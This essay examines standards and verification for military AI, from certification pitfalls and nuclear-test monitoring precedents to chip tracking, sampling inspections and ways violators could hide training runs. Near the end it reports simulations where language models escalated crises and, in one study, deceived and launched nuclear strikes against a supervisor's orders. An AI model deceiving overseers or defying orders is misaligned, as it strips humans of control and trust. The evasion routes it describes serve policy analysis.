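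In 2021, NATO members adopted six common principles for military AI, including reliability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. A NATO review board began work on a certification standard in February 2023 and hoped to finish it that year, but NATO has published little about how an outsider could use such a standard to pass or fail a system. Even a finished standard might not produce uniform weapons. NATO has a common standard for 155-millimetre artillery shells, but Admiral Rob Bauer, then chair of its Military Committee, said in 2023 that 14 countries reserved the right to deviate from it.

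In 2024, IEEE's research group on autonomy in defence systems published a framework identifying the human decisions made throughout a system's life, from first design to retirement. It helps to show that control depends on the programmer and the buyer as well as the officer who launches the weapon. The framework offers guidance but no test. The same year, IEEE published a standard on fail-safe design, a project Cihon had singled out in 2019, which engineers could choose to use for weapons.

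### A 95% certificate in a new region

Suppose a laboratory certifies that a program distinguishes military from civilian vehicles with 95% accuracy, and an army then uses it in a region the test didn't cover.

The figure may be a poor measure of performance even on the original test. If 950 of the 1,000 test pictures showed civilian vehicles, a program that labelled everything civilian would score 95% without finding any tanks. A program that found all 50 tanks but mistook 50 civilian vehicles for tanks would get the same score. ISO/IEC TS 4213, one of the specifications that Chinese experts led, describes measures that distinguish between these two kinds of error.

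An average can also hide a weakness in one environment. Suppose 90% of the pictures came from deserts, where the program was right 97% of the time, and 10% came from snowy places, where it was right 77% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 95%. If the new region is snowy, the error rate is 23% instead of 5%, even though nobody has changed the program or falsified the certificate.

A good standard could require that:

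- the certificate gives missed targets and false alarms separately for each type of terrain, weather and vehicle;
- it lists the tested conditions and is not valid outside them;
- the army tests the program on local pictures before using it;
- the program asks an operator when a picture looks unfamiliar;
- developers repeat the tests after every update and include camouflage and decoys.

A local test on about 300 independent pictures of civilian vehicles, if it produced no false alarms, would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. But 300 pictures of the same road on one morning are not independent, and an army may struggle to collect independent ones during a war. Programs also do not reliably detect conditions they can't handle, so the fourth requirement would need its own test.

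| Rule | What happens when the army moves the program |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nothing, if the program is purely military |
| Article 36 | The state decides whether it needs another legal review |
| US Directive 3000.09 | An autonomous weapon may need new approval if the environment is substantially different. If a person selects the targets, the senior review doesn't apply. |
| NATO principles | Members should test the system for well-defined uses, but there is no public pass mark |
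| IEEE framework | It prompts officials to ask who made the decision, but binds nobody |

Engineers can't settle what the pass mark should be. Most recognition programs have an adjustable confidence threshold for labelling something a tank. Suppose one setting finds 95 of 100 tanks and wrongly flags ten of 1,000 civilian vehicles, while a stricter one finds 80 tanks and wrongly flags one civilian vehicle. A test can measure these rates, but whether finding 15 more tanks justifies nine more false alarms depends on the law of war, the danger to the army's own soldiers and how much a society values the lives of people on the other side. Governments also have to decide whether a person must check each target, whether the program may look for people as well as vehicles, and who is responsible if it is wrong.

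### What rivals could share

Rival militaries have agreed on technical rules before. In 2014, 21 countries, including the United States and China, approved the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which gives naval crews standard signals and advice on safe manoeuvres. The code is voluntary, and following it reveals nothing about a ship's weapons. It has not prevented every dangerous encounter. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer passed within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* in the South China Sea, although both crews had the code available.

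The equivalent for military AI would be shared terms and test methods, with each army keeping its scores secret. Both sides could use TS 4213, or the specification on controlling automated systems that Chinese experts also led, without showing each other a weapon. Doing so would be in their own interest, since an army doesn't want to fire at the wrong vehicle or start a war by mistake. Publishing the results would be riskier, because an enemy who learned that a program's accuracy fell to 77% in snow would know when to attack, and one who learned which decoys fooled it would build more of them. But if the results stay secret, neither government can tell whether the other ran the tests.

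## Verification: making an agreement checkable

Under a treaty, a government gives something up because the other side does too, so it wants proof that the other side is complying. A government that has promised nothing in return doesn't need to see its rival's test results. Negotiators tend to leave out limits that nobody can check, so technical work affects treaties most directly through verification. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but still allowed underground tests, partly because they doubted that seismologists could detect them.

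### Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

The doubts went back to September 1957, when the United States carried out Rainier, the first fully contained underground nuclear explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no farther than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, the commission changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres (Console 2025, *The GSE Story*).

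In 1958, Soviet and Western experts met in Geneva to discuss how to monitor a nuclear test ban. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 monitoring stations, which would correctly identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the other 10% to rule out a bomb. The Soviets estimated that there would be 20 such cases a year, and the Americans estimated 100. This disagreement about seismology mattered because the number of cases would affect how many foreign inspectors entered the Soviet Union.

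Nobody built the network, but experts kept meeting occasionally until 1973, when the Swedish researchers Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson concluded that such meetings would achieve nothing. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), with members from East and West, and asked it to specify a worldwide system of stations, communication links and data centres.

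The GSE ran three large trials, mainly on natural earthquakes, so no government had to explode a bomb or reveal one.

- In 1984 stations sent short summaries of each signal over the world weather service's network.
- In 1991 they added full recordings, which centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed.
- From January 1995 a single prototype centre in Arlington collected the data. More than 50 countries took part.

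The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, twenty years after the GSE's first meeting. The treaty organisation in Vienna then took over the prototype's software. The Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025) counts more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since. Monitoring doesn't explain all of the decline, because the main nuclear powers had largely stopped testing for political reasons by 1996, and the treaty has never entered into force. But when governments did want a ban, they could include a working monitoring system in the treaty.

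The Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) had long mandates, chose its own leaders and could rely on national institutes to pay for seismic stations. AI has no equivalent, because the Geneva group on autonomous weapons negotiates texts and does not design equipment.

### Counting warheads through a sealed canister

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which had three warheads, but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which had one. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators feared that such a canister could hide an SS-20.

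Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, designed a detector that counted the neutrons coming through the canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes its use. In 1989 an American team measured known missiles of both types, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. In later inspections, a reading within 50% of the benchmark cleared the missile. If the difference was larger, the Soviet hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened regardless of its reading.

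The wide margin was safe because three warheads emit far more neutrons than one. The inspectors learned how many warheads were inside, but not how they were built. That mattered because, as *Radiation detection in treaty verification* notes, no other check in the treaty covered the nuclear parts of the missiles. According to Sandia Lab News, inspectors later used the same equipment under the START and New START treaties.

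### A logbook for AI chips

A large AI training run has no neutrons to count, but it does need thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Most later proposals for verifying limits on AI training build on a scheme by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model by DeepMind, proposed three measures:

- At random moments, each chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model's weights then in its memory and record a hash. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that identifies the copy without revealing it.
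- The developer would keep a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors could have short stretches of the training rerun, to see whether one saved version really leads to the next.
- Governments would track every advanced chip from the factory to its owner, so that inspectors had a complete list to choose from.

To hide a forbidden run, a developer would have to fake a training history that ended in exactly the weights whose fingerprint the chip had stored. Shavit thought this would be very hard but couldn't prove it, and other researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier method of the same kind. The scheme also has to distinguish AI training from other uses of the same chips, such as climate modelling, and Shavit had no straightforward way to do that.

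*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowing, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If one layer fails, another may still detect a violation.

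### Where the chips are

New chips are easier to count because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the necessary lithography machines. But counting the chips that leave a factory doesn't establish who has them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

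After a chip is sold, its owner can be asked to prove where it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check that uses features already built into advanced chips. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply after 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur can't be in China. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the chip's key.

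Developers have demonstrated a prototype of this check on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). The check may soon have a legal basis in the United States, where the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism against smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed including a group of chip bills in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

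The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the bill's chip-tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that "of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

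### What the chips did

A location check can't distinguish a chip used to answer customers' questions from one used to train a forbidden model. The simplest remedy is to require developers to report their large training runs. The EU's AI Act already requires them to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Such reports are useful when developers are honest, but a treaty between rivals also needs a way to detect false ones.

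Some of the necessary hardware is already on the market. Nvidia and other chip designers offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and reveals only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic. However, Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that more research is needed before such features can be used to prove what a frontier training run did.

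Recent designs cover other parts of the scheme. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) sets out a protocol for recomputing selected blocks of a training run inside secure hardware and comparing the results with the developer's records. The protocol allows small numerical differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far only a schematic design, that would record all traffic entering and leaving a cluster of chips. Power meters are cheaper, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a meter alone can't confirm that a developer ran the work it declared.

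Physical inspection needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, if governments let them in. Where inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, they can at least make sure the chips are off. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require this.

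| Method | State in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips to their owners | In use, from sales records and public sources | Perhaps a million chips unaccounted for |
| Timed location checks | Prototype | Don't show what a chip is doing |
| Reports of large training runs | Required by EU law | Depend on the developer's honesty |
| Confidential computing | On sale, with one pilot for safety tests | A state could probably break it |
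| Weight logs and training records | Design | No proven way to detect a false record |
| Devices that record network traffic | Design | Analysing the traffic is unsolved |
| Power meters | Meters exist, reliable analysis doesn't | Can't show which work ran |
| Inspectors and cameras | Ready, with nuclear precedents | Need access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Ready | Nobody knows how well they would work |

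### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Suppose a fraction f of a country's chips took part in a forbidden run and that each of them holds evidence of it. A chip chosen at random is clean with probability 1 − f, so n random chips are all clean with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one guilty chip is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 1% and inspectors check 300 chips, they have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching the violation. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of chips, so checking 300 would be enough in a country with 100,000 chips or ten million, as long as 1% of them took part in the violation.

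| Share of chips in the forbidden run | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |

A training run of fixed size uses a smaller share of the chips in a country that has more of them, so inspectors there must check more chips to catch it. Shavit's full formula also accounts for chips that happened to record nothing. If each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in a month-long run will hold evidence. In the 1% case, inspectors would then have to check about 315 chips.

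Shavit estimated that inspectors would have to check 232,000 chips a year worldwide to have a 90% chance of catching any run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end, assuming the world has ten million fast chips. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 active nuclear inspectors at the IAEA in 2021. Money and staff are therefore not the main obstacle.

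Auditors have to choose the chips at random and give no warning, since a company that knows the date of an audit can move its chips beforehand. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill provides only for "periodic" audits and makes even those optional.

### Chips that nobody declared

Sampling works only if the inspectors' list of chips is complete. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, declares 90,000 and trains a forbidden model on the other 10,000. A tenth of its chips were used to break the rule, but none of those are on the list, so f is 0 for the inspectors. Their chance of finding a violation, 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ, is therefore 0 even if they check all 90,000 declared chips.

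In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that hidden chips are the weakest point. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

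Investigators can also look for the buildings. The next table shows what is visible from outside, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long each site would take to reach two possible limits. The time calculation assumes that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. MIRI's draft uses the lower limit, 10²⁴ operations.

| H100 chips | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
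|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 79 years |

A program for recognising data centres in satellite pictures found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, a strict limit is harder to enforce than a loose one, because a violator would need a large and fairly conspicuous site to exceed 10²⁶ operations within a year, but could exceed 10²⁴ with a container of chips behind a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten add that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a state hides it. A violator could also split a run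 among many small sites.

Whistleblowers may reveal secret training runs that satellites miss. If 200 people know about a run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the sampling formula gives an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. Both figures hold only if people decide independently, which is doubtful when a state can pick loyal staff and threaten their families. Whistleblowers are least useful against a small site run by a harsh government, and satellites would probably miss such a site too.

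Preventing hidden stocks of chips would be much easier than finding them later. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the option of restraining AI if its hardware becomes too hard to track. It recommends selling fewer chips to small buyers and giving them access through large data centres instead. The drawback would be more power for the few companies that own those data centres.

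### When better methods need fewer chips

Efficiency gains weaken a limit on computation and also make violations harder to find. If the computation needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 of the same chips in three years. The site would shrink from one that satellites can find to one that looks like a hospital, and faster chips would shrink it further. Sampling would also be less likely to catch a forbidden run, because the run would be a smaller share of total computation.

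Baker and colleagues accept this objection. They think a limit on computation probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely, and that verification should focus on watching the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production or expensive experiments with new algorithms, but this would have serious drawbacks. Their answer is convincing for dangers that people can defend against within a few years, such as new hacking methods, but weak for anyone who believes that a single superintelligence would be a catastrophe whenever it was built. In that case, a delay of a few years would help only if researchers used it to solve the underlying problem.

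Limits on training also do not prevent some kinds of harm. Shavit conceded that once a forbidden model exists, people can copy its weights undetected and run it on ordinary computers.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

Companies and governments also object that an inspector who can see what a chip did might steal a model worth billions. INF inspectors solved a similar problem by measuring from outside. Shavit's equivalent is a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have examined, with no connection to the outside world. The developer first hands over only hashes of its records. Later it loads the records themselves into the trusted cluster, which reruns parts of the training, and the inspectors learn only whether the developer passed. Developers who don't want foreigners in their data centres could remove the storage from the selected chips and send them to a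 neutral site.

Such arrangements can keep leaks small if both sides trust the equipment, but that trust is hard to establish. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws, the company denied that its products had any backdoors (Taipei Times, 2025). In the same week, a US official confirmed that the government was exploring ways to build better location tracking into chips. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder what else such a feature would send to Washington, and an American official would have the same doubts about a Huawei chip. Both countries would probably find it easier to accept separate devices that engineers from each side have taken apart and tested than features inside one country's chips.

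A government could also abuse verification at home, because knowing what every large cluster is doing gives it a lot of power over its own companies and researchers. Baker and colleagues would therefore limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware.

### Weapons that change after the inspection

None of these methods helps much to verify a ban on autonomous weapons. A program that recognises vehicles can be trained on a modest number of chips and runs on a small processor inside a drone, so the amount of computing power a developer uses reveals very little. The forbidden feature may be a few lines of code that let the drone attack without an operator's approval.

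If inspectors visit a base, compute the hash of each drone's software and find that it matches an approved version, they know only which program was on the drones during the inspection. A technician can install another that night in minutes, even by radio. Inspections with the neutron detectors didn't have this problem, because warheads can't be added to a missile remotely. Inspecting the program also raises the secrecy problem in its worst form, because an enemy who knows how a drone picks its targets will know how to fool it.

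Checking a drone for a radio link doesn't help much either, because a drone that can attack without a human operator may well carry one. Its owner can promise always to use the link, but will be most tempted to break that promise in a war, when the enemy jams the signal.

Investigators have a better chance of checking how an army used a weapon than what the weapon could do. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed that armies keep sealed records of each attack, including the operator's commands. If an army deposited a hash of each record with an outside body at the time, it couldn't rewrite the record later without being caught. It could still refuse to hand the record over or claim that the drone had been destroyed, but doing so repeatedly would attract suspicion. The method couldn't stop anyone from building such weapons in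 peacetime.

### Should AI researchers lead?

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, though they write for themselves. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, argue as follows:

1. Arms control has reduced catastrophic risks in the past through agreements that benefited both sides.
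2. Its diplomats and its technical methods are not ready for military AI, which poses problems that nobody has fully understood or defined.
3. The present risks of military AI show that arms control needs new approaches and new tools.
4. AI researchers must therefore take a leading role in developing them, together with arms control experts.

For the third step, they cite experiments in which language models played military or foreign policy leaders in simulated crises. All five models in a 2024 study escalated the conflict at first, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. A later study of 12 newer models found deception, as well as nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Nothing is at stake in a simulation, and no army is known to have given a model such authority, so these results don't predict how a real crisis would go. They do illustrate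 the verification problem, because inspectors have no accepted test to show beforehand whether a rival's model might behave this way, and researchers' methods for reading a neural network's inner workings are too immature to tell.

The first three steps support the need for people who understand AI, but "leading" requires more. The seismologists of the GSE led the technical work, yet even they needed a mandate from governments and waited two decades for a treaty. The record of expert influence suggests that scientists have more effect on what an agreement contains than on whether it is reached. Fujimoto and Benz partly agree. They admit that the time for AI arms control "may not be now" and suggest confidence-building measures in the meantime.

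One of their research ideas is to monitor computing power only in military AI, where they suppose it tracks danger more closely than in AI generally. They call for studies to test this. It may be true of large planning and command systems, but it looks doubtful for drones, since a small program can be enough to find a target.

Some critics argue that arms control weakens a country's security, because a state that proves its compliance may reveal weaknesses an enemy can exploit. This objection is much stronger for AI than it was for missiles, because the evidence of compliance and the secret are often the same piece of software. Another objection is that a successful agreement can make war more likely by upsetting a balance of power that had kept the peace. Some critics also consider arms control futile, because a treaty doesn't remove the conflict of interests that made the parties arm. But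 the INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles while the two sides were still rivals.

The hardest case for Fujimoto and Benz is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had a verification system. They attribute this to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most of the research. All three factors apply to AI, and Fujimoto and Benz expect software to be even harder to verify. They argue that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, which is a reason to look for a verification method but doesn't show that one exists. If arms control proves too risky for now, they recommend that countries develop AI cautiously and keep talking.

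For large training runs, researchers already have specific problems to work on, such as detecting a false training record or building a recording device that both sides trust. They could test solutions on harmless models, just as seismologists used earthquakes to test their methods of detecting nuclear explosions. For autonomous weapons, nobody has yet found a measurement that inspectors could use to check compliance, as they can use neutron counts for nuclear weapons.
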